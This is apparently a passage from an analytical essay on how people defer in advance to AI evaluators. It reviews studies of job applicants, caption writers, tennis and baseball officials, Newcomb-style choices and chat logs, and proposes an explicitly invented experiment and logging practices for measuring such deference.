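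The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same freelance job twice on the platform Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one, and drew 278 applicants. On a seven-point scale from intuitive to analytical, applicants' self-ratings averaged 4.41 with the AI assessor and 4.02 with the human one, but the platform did not allow proper random assignment. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through a company's assessment games. The more these applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they said they had adjusted their behavior. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported adjustment.

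Applicants may also be wrong about what the software rewards. If an employer wants intuitive people and its software selects for them, applicants who stress their analytical side hurt their own chances and make the employer's choice worse. Nobody would gain power from this mistaken anticipation.

### Workers with an AI evaluator

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs each, and paid a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. About half the workers learned that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest learned that a graduate student would. Both kinds of grader then graded every caption.

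| | Workers who expected ChatGPT | Workers who expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from human graders (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Almog and colleagues concluded that workers with an AI evaluator wrote longer captions of lower quality. Human graders scored these captions 0.10 points higher, which seems to contradict that conclusion, but the graders also favored long captions. An extra 100 characters was worth about one point, so the 22 extra characters in these captions should have added about 0.22 points. The captions were therefore worse for their length. Almog and colleagues treated pasting as a sign that workers had used outside tools, such as ChatGPT itself.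 Outside tools don't explain the lower quality, since pasted captions tended to get better grades.

These workers were probably not adapting to the judgment they expected from ChatGPT. If they were, they did it badly, because ChatGPT judged the captions written for a human evaluator to be better. They may have cared less about its evaluation than about a person's. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, workers with a human evaluator averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Workers may also have pasted less when they expected a person because they thought a person would disapprove. In that case, they were adjusting to the human evaluator's expected reaction, not to ChatGPT's. A group with no evaluator would have helped separate these explanations.

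### Officials whom a machine can overrule

The best field evidence comes from sport, where a machine can publicly reverse an official's decision. In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, decided each challenge, and a large screen showed the result. Officials still made the first call without seeing that result.

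*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls in 109 tennis matches without challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could identify mistakes in both periods. With challenges, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when a ball landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 points less often when it landed up to 20 millimeters inside.

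Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the more awkward reversal. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the ball was out and the point is usually settled. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. The officials were apparently anticipating this dispute as well as Hawk-Eye's ruling. If they had only been trying to match Hawk-Eye, both kinds of mistake should have become rarer.

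This fits Friedrich's rule unusually well. The record includes visible reversals, but officials also changed their behavior on calls that nobody challenged. Within matches, their later close calls shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed. However, tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the estimates become less precise when Almog and colleagues compare only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges. The researchers also cannot tell whether officials would have responded the same way to a human reviewer with a video screen.

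In a newer case, Major League Baseball let players challenge umpires' ball and strike calls in 2026, with an automated system making the final ruling. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and finds that the edges of umpires' called strike zone moved toward the automated zone in 2026, by more than earlier trends would predict. After the system overturned a call, umpires briefly adjusted their calls near the same edge, but the change did not consistently last into the next game.

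The system overturned 53.6% of the 8,447 challenged calls, so umpires had good reason to expect reversals. But the league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone that year. Umpires would move toward the automated zone whether they feared a public correction or were conscientiously applying the new definition. Lee and colleagues measured every season against one fixed reference zone, so they can show that the calls moved but not which motive was responsible.

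### A prediction that nobody made

People may also adjust to an AI system that can no longer react to what they do. Naito and Shirado (2026) showed this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 if the system had predicted they would take only Box B and nothing if it had predicted they would take both.

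| Participant takes | AI predicted Box B alone | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the prediction was, but in the first experiment 41 of 100 people took only Box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second experiment, with 601 participants, 42–45% took only Box B with the AI and 15.3% did with a random device. A short chat with an AI system before the choice made no significant difference. In the two experiments combined, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

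About 43% of participants in the AI groups gave up the dollar. If the AI had always predicted Box B alone, each of them would have lost $1 out of a possible $4, and the groups' total earnings would have been 10.7% below the maximum. If it had always predicted both boxes, each would have lost the only dollar available, and total earnings would have been 42.9% below the maximum.

Some participants may have treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons this way and thinks the AI is right with probability q would expect 3q dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from both boxes, so Box B alone looks better only if q is above two thirds. Participants' estimates averaged about 62%, below that threshold, and were similar whether people took one box or both. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest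 that those who gave up the dollar also felt a pull to act as they had expected to. A taste for gambling may have contributed, since people who liked risk were more likely to take Box B alone.

The effect weakened with experience but did not disappear. In a five-round version, one group faced an AI that always predicted both boxes, so anyone who took Box B alone got nothing and saw the prediction fail. The share who did so fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the share with a random device in the earlier experiment. The prediction was correct for anyone who took both boxes, so not everyone in the group had seen it fail repeatedly. For another group, the AI always predicted Box B alone. The AI's predictions never changed, but their accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people's choices moved toward them.

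In fact, no AI system predicted anything or recommended a choice. The participants treated the AI as well informed about them, but they had no reason to think it preferred either choice, so they weren't yielding to what it wanted. This isn't Friedrich's rule, but it shows that an AI system can change behavior without sending any advice, the possibility that Oberman's measure of an oracle's power leaves out.

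Predictions by human experts also produce the effect. In written scenarios about a job interview, a phone-data coupon and a freelance job, people made the equivalent choice 10.6% of the time with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

### Users who ask what to do

Chat logs show people handing over ordinary decisions to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some users asked what to text a partner and apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged. Others asked whether they were in the right and accepted its verdict on the people in their lives. A few called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

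Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over actions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least one kind at a moderate or severe level. Users also rated such conversations more favorably than average.

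Most of these users seem to have trusted Claude as better informed, and some said things like "you know better than me". Asking permission looks more like yielding to what they thought Claude wanted, although some of those conversations were role-play. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is disempowering only if it leads people to believe falsehoods or act against their own values. They found a few clear cases, including users who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it.

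In nearly all these conversations, the user asked and Claude answered, so they are evidence that people defer to Claude after it answers, but not that they defer to it in advance. If someone has learned what Claude would say about an argument with a partner and acts on it without asking, there is no conversation to log.

### Hiding a reliance on AI

Anticipating how another person will react sometimes makes people follow an AI system less. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify objects in blurred photographs. After each first answer, the worker saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. A human resources specialist would then score the workers to help decide whom to rehire at double the pay. The specialist would see every worker's accuracy, but only for some workers would also see how often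 they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers switched in 30.5% of rounds when the specialist couldn't see it and 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when switching was visible, and they did not become better at spotting bad recommendations. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the specialist had been instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task, again with AI help. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose switching was private, their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose switching was visible.

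The fear was reasonable, judging by how some of the workers rated each other when Almog rehired them. They were paid according to how accurate their chosen colleagues were, yet they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog also tried to reassure workers by telling them that the specialist already knew of their good records, but this made no difference.

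Here B is the worker, A is the human specialist, and following the AI is the option that B gives up. A researcher who measured trust in AI by how often people follow it would have mistaken some of this fear for distrust. Fear of other people can also make someone follow AI more. The tennis paper by Almog and colleagues cites research by Alex Albright on American bail judges, whose decisions responded to a lenient algorithmic recommendation even when the information about risk was the same. This is consistent with judges using the recommendation as an excuse in case a release went wrong. A judge who does this is deferring to the public's expected reaction.

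### The system or its operator

Even when people adapt to an AI system's expected judgment, someone else may hold the power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes that a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and is not under the "effective control" of another agent. If the people who designed or deployed the system control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. Lazar thinks a system may hold power itself when its behavior comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for those people to control.

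By this test Hawk-Eye has no power over tennis officials. It can only show where the ball landed, and the sport's authorities decide who may challenge a call and what follows a reversal. Baseball's automated strike zone has no power over umpires either, because the league set its bottom and top, at 27% and 53.5% of the batter's height. If the league announced that it was raising the top to 55%, umpires who feared reversals would presumably start calling higher strikes.

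Hiring software usually belongs with these cases, but Lazar's test doesn't address the fact that an employer can control its software without controlling the software's reputation. Suppose an employer resets its software to reward intuition and tells nobody. Applicants would go on stressing how analytical they are, because their beliefs come from a general stereotype about AI. Until the employer tells applicants what the software rewards, it can't use their anticipation to get what it wants. Naito and Shirado's experiment is the extreme case, because there was no AI predictor to hold any power. Whatever power there was belonged to the researchers, who controlled what participants believed.

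Gig workers often have to guess at the rules too. *Pacifying the Algorithm* (2020), an analysis of 12,294 comments in an online community of freelancers, describes "anticipatory compliance" with the algorithms of platforms such as Upwork. To stay on the platform, workers undervalued their work, contacted fewer clients, tried not to attract attention and kept their emotions in check. The article argues that workers help to create the algorithm's power by complying with what they assume it does. They do help to create its reputation, but the platform can change the algorithm, explain it or leave workers guessing. The comments can't show how workers would have behaved without the algorithm. Some of the rules they describe may not exist, but to the extent that workers are right about them, the platform has the power.

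Chatbots are harder to classify. Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. But he points out that when a model refuses requests that break a company's terms of service, the company is using it to govern people. A user who stops making such requests is complying in advance with the company. Training may also give a model a tendency that its developer neither intended nor knows about, such as marking down a certain style of writing. Users who learn to avoid that style are not complying with the developer, because it has no effective control over the tendency until someone discovers it. After that, leaving it in place is the developer's choice.

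Lazar also asks how much a party can affect each person, how much of that person's life it can affect, and how many people it can affect. A shift of a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale indicates very little power over one applicant. But if thousands of employers used the same screening software, its vendor could change how a large part of the workforce presents itself just by announcing that the software now rewards something else.

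## Designing a test for advance deference to an AI system

There is already a measure for the kind of power that a vendor of screening software could have over applicants. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest change in participants' behavior that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

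F is the set of changes the firm could make, and N is the number of participants. For each participant u, z(u) describes what u does now, and z_f(u) describes what u would do if the firm made change f. The function dist measures how far apart those two are, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all participants.

This measure does account for people adapting. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, a platform's video creators change the length, type or description of their videos to suit its ranking algorithm. Elsewhere in the paper, a firm loses all its performative power once a rival offers an identical service. Staff who work under an AI reviewer usually have no rival reviewer to turn to, so competition would not protect them this way.

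In the X/Y example, we can count a switch between plans as a distance of 1. If A publicly gave up striking, a B who fears A would switch from Y to X, so A scores 1. But an A that strikes only three times in ten also scores 1, because B would switch from X to Y if A announced that it would always strike. The measure therefore shows how far A could move B, not how far it already does. To measure present deference, an investigator has to restrict F to a single change, in which A gives up its strike and B knows it. The feared A then scores 1, and the one that strikes three times in ten scores 0.

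Performative power also doesn't measure whether people respond in the way the firm wants. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator need not know what the firm is trying to achieve. That is convenient for a regulator, but a firm scores just as highly when people misread its algorithm and do the opposite of what it wants.

### Rearranging search results

Because the formula takes a maximum, the effect of any one change is a lower bound on performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt used this bound to study online search in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw the page, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625, nearly all on Google.

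When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original first result fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping it with the third result reduced its clicks by more than half. On the 3% of searches where Google showed a shopping box, the combination of ads, boxes and a one-place drop reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They supposed that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. They assumed an average loss of 0.8 × 66%, or about 53%, in those two positions. Under these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

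The volunteers were responding to the page in front of them, so none of this is advance compliance. Nobody announced the changes, and in a trial run users gave no sign of noticing them. This was necessary because the method assumes that what happens in one search does not affect how people behave in the next. That assumption would have been false if users had learned to expect odd results. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. Because this kind of design has to prevent users from learning what to expect, it can't measure learned deference.

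The formula is more flexible than the experiment, because an investigator could also count an announcement as an action by the firm. Hardt and colleagues think of the action as putting a new algorithm into use, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise describes people who respond with full knowledge of the algorithm in use. If announcements don't count, the measure misses adaptation to a change that people only expect, such as video makers lengthening their videos because they have heard that next month's ranking will favor long ones.

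### Four groups of staff

To measure advance deference, a test has to vary what people expect. The design below is invented, and so are its results.

A company asks 1,200 staff to place one order each, with either supplier X, which is cheaper, or supplier Y, which delivers faster. An AI reviewer will look at each choice afterward. The company has built two versions of the reviewer, one that gives more weight to price and favors X, and one that gives more weight to delivery and favors Y. For half the staff, the reviewer can overturn the choice. For the other half, it only files an opinion, which changes nothing. The company randomly assigns 300 people to each of the four combinations and tells them truthfully which supplier their reviewer favors and whether it can overturn their choice.

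| | Share choosing X when the reviewer favors X | Share choosing X when the reviewer favors Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer can overturn the choice | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Reviewer cannot overturn the choice | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

When the AI reviewer can overrule staff, flipping its preference produces a 35-point gap in their choices. Some of these staff may follow the reviewer because they think it is a good judge of suppliers. But that reason applies equally when the reviewer has no power, and the gap is then 12 points. The difference, 35 − 12 = 23 points, estimates the effect of the expected reaction apart from trust in the AI's judgment, and only this part of the gap is evidence for Friedrich's rule.

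We get the same figure by reading down the columns. The power to overturn raises the share choosing X by 8 points when the reviewer favors X and lowers it by 15 points when the reviewer favors Y, and 8 + 15 = 23. A company that tested only the Y-favoring reviewer would see the 15-point drop but couldn't be sure what caused it. For example, the prospect of any binding review might make people play safe and choose the faster supplier, whichever supplier the reviewer favored.

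To find the margin of error, we multiply each group's share by one minus that share and add the results, which gives 0.21 + 0.2275 + 0.2356 + 0.25 = 0.9231. Dividing by the 300 people in each group and taking the square root gives 0.055. Multiplying by 1.96, for 95% confidence, gives about 0.11, or 11 points. The estimated effect is 23 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 12 to 34 points.

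The subtraction works only if staff trust the reviewer equally whether or not it has power. They may trust a reviewer with power more, because a company is more likely to let a system overrule people if the system is good. Some of the 23 points would then be due to trust. The company could truthfully tell staff that a lottery decided how much power their reviewer has, but that would also reveal that other groups exist.

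The reviewer's opinion of a particular order must stay hidden until the person has chosen, or the test will measure how people respond to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure that does this. A person and an AI system first decide independently, and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. The paper goes too far in calling the human decision "outside AI influence", because someone who knows what the system usually favors can guess its opinion without seeing it.

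Like the tennis study, the four groups also can't show whether people defer more to an AI reviewer than to a human one. The company could add four groups with a human reviewer, much as Almog and colleagues did in the caption experiment. But each estimate of deference would be uncertain by 11 points, so the difference between them would be uncertain by about 15. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 2,800 people in each of the eight groups, so most organizations could detect only a very large difference between deference to AI and deference to people.

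### The same reviewer in the log

Suppose the company had run no test and had only the log of a reviewer that favors Y and can overturn staff choices. The reviewer overturned 3 of 300 choices, or 1%. A manager reading the log would probably conclude that staff make their own decisions and the reviewer catches an occasional mistake.

In the test, 105 of the 300 people under this reviewer chose X, compared with 150 of the 300 whose Y-favoring reviewer had no power. The prospect of a reversal therefore shifted about 45 choices from X to Y, or 15 for every choice the reviewer visibly overturned. With the 3 reversals included, supplier Y received 198 orders instead of 150.

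In the log, the reviewer let 102 of the 105 X orders stand. Staff may therefore have been wrong to worry, or they may have chosen X only when they correctly expected it to pass. To find out which, the company can take the orders for which people chose Y, change the supplier to X, and submit them to a copy of the reviewer whose verdicts have no effect. If the copy overturns 80% of them, the staff were right to hold back, but if it overturns only 3%, they had little reason to.

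One advantage of studying AI systems is that the company can ask a copy of an AI reviewer how it would have ruled on proposals that staff never submitted, which the decision record leaves out. The copy has to be the same version and receive the same information. A president probably couldn't say reliably which of the bills Congress never sent him he would have vetoed. The copy can't show what staff would have chosen without the reviewer, so the company still needs the test.

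### How the test can go wrong

Many of the likely failures make the estimate too small. The table shows what the 23-point estimate would be under one invented assumption about each failure.

| Failure | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison group already defers | A quarter of the staff whose reviewer has no power act as if it could overturn them | 17 points |
| Staff in different groups talk | A fifth of every group act on the other groups' rule about overturning | 14 points |
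| Staff are mistaken about the AI | A tenth of every group think the reviewer favors the opposite supplier | 18 points |
| Old habits persist | A fifth of every group choose Y whatever they hear | 18 points |
| Everyone defers | All staff act as if the reviewer could overturn them | 0 points |

People in the comparison group may already defer because they have worked under a reviewer that could overrule them, and they doubt that this one lacks that power. Newcomers are a better comparison, although they may arrive with general ideas about what AI systems favor. Records from before the company had a reviewer are another fallback.

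But older records can have the same fault. Almog and colleagues report that television commentators could already use Hawk-Eye replays before tennis players could challenge calls, so officials risked public criticism for their mistakes. Lee and colleagues note that people were using camera data on pitches to evaluate baseball umpires long before the 2026 challenge system. If officials had begun adjusting to that scrutiny, comparisons with the earlier years understate how much machine judgment changed their calls overall.

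Talk between groups can bias the result in either direction. It usually makes the groups more alike, which shrinks the estimate. But staff who hear that colleagues have a stricter reviewer may enjoy their freedom and deliberately ignore what their own reviewer favors. That would reduce the 12-point gap and make the estimate too large. The caption experiment largely avoided the problem by recruiting people separately online and telling each about only one evaluator. A company whose staff share offices can instead assign each office as a whole to one group. This reduces precision somewhat, because colleagues tend to make similar choices. With ten people per office and a correlation of 0.05 between their choices, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the margin of error grows from 11 points to 13.

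Even if everyone understands the instructions, the test has a further problem because it tells staff what the reviewer favors, and in ordinary work they may be wrong about that. Suppose a fifth group works under a reviewer that favors X and can overturn choices, but isn't told what the reviewer favors. If only 45% of this group choose X, compared with 70% of the informed group, the test greatly overstates how far the reviewer currently moves staff toward X. The fifth group's result is therefore the one to use for any claim about the reviewer's current power.

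It also helps to ask people, after they choose, how likely they thought a reversal was. Asking whether the reviewer influenced them is less useful. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), adapting an AI adviser to participants' context changed their decisions without detectably changing how much they trusted or liked the adviser. People's explanations of their own choices may similarly fail to reveal an AI system's influence.

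### Habits and the length of the test

The best way to deal with habit is to stagger the dates on which people start and stop using the AI system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial design for AI systems that advise professionals such as doctors. Some people have the system throughout, some never have it, some start on different dates, and some stop on different dates. Of the 274 earlier trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they get used to a system.

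The design also applies to a reviewer who can overturn decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company records how many people choose Y on the same day six months into a trial.

| History with a Y-favoring reviewer | Share choosing Y |
|---|---|
| Never had one | 50% |
| First day under one | 58% |
| Six months under one | 65% |
| Six months under one, then none from that day | 60% |

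The reviewer shifts choices by 8 points immediately and by another 7 as people get used to it, for a total of 15. On the day the reviewer is removed, choices shift back by only 5 points, so an investigator who looked only at that day would conclude that it had mattered very little. Following the same people for longer would show whether the other 10 points fade.

Randomly switching the reviewer's power on and off between one person's decisions would be cheaper, but Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design gives a biased answer if results consistently rise or consistently fall with more earlier exposure. Here, people who have learned to choose Y would carry that habit into decisions where the reviewer has no power.

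The design assumes that people don't respond to a start or stop before it happens. The company should therefore either not tell people their dates in advance or measure the change from the day people learn them.

A short test may even get the direction of the effect wrong. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied an AI reviewer that the software platform GitHub introduced in February 2025. It comments on proposed changes to a project's code, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept them. After projects adopted it, people submitted more changes at first but fewer later, while submissions from automated accounts stayed high. The changes people submitted also became much smaller.

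Xu and colleagues had predicted a fall in human contributions, partly because people who expect harsh judgment from an AI reviewer may become more cautious. Such caution may well be part of the explanation, but contributors also receive the reviewer's comments, so the study can't separate the effect of what they expected from the effect of what they experienced. Someone who had studied only the early period would have reported that the AI reviewer encouraged people to contribute.

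### When everyone already defers

The last row of the earlier table is the most misleading, because the estimate is zero although deference is at its strongest. If nobody believes that the reviewer is powerless, the gap is 35 points whether or not the reviewer can overturn choices, so the difference between the two gaps is zero. The company should therefore always report both gaps. Two gaps of 35 points would show that staff follow whatever they think the reviewer favors, for reasons the test can't separate.

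That result still doesn't show what staff would choose if they had never worked with AI. An office that doesn't yet use the system may help, as may older records if the work hasn't changed much. Once every office has the reviewer and recruits have grown up with similar systems, there may be no good comparison left. The company can best prepare for this by introducing the reviewer office by office in random order and leaving a few offices without it for as long as possible.

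### What to log from the start

The most useful records come from before staff know anything about the reviewer. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a system can run silently, so that researchers see its recommendation for each case but the person deciding doesn't. A few months of this would show how often staff chose what the reviewer favored when they couldn't have been deferring to it. If they agreed with it 50% of the time before the announcement and 65% afterward, with reversals at 1%, the company would have good reason to run the full test. The company can tell staff that it is trying out a new system, as long as it doesn't reveal what the system favors.

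After the launch, the company should record each person's choice before the reviewer's opinion appears, along with any drafts the person abandoned. It should keep a working copy of every version of the reviewer so that it can later submit to it the options people didn't choose. The company also needs the date and wording of everything it told staff about what the reviewer favors and can overturn, since a test of anticipation depends on when people heard about a change. Records of staff start dates and any earlier experience with AI reviewers would help investigators find suitable newcomers.

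The log should show whether the reviewer examined each choice, because a choice that stands only because the reviewer never looked at it is no evidence of what the reviewer would allow. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about baseball, where players may leave a call unchallenged because they accepted it, missed the mistake or were saving their challenge for later. A short survey every few months could ask staff how likely the reviewer would be to overturn each option in a few sample cases, to check whether their expectations match its behavior.

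This recording can cause the problem it is meant to detect, because staff who think that managers read their abandoned drafts will start to censor the drafts too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' extension recorded the position of each result that people clicked but not what they had searched for. A company could likewise record only whether a first draft named X or Y, and show that record to researchers but not to managers.
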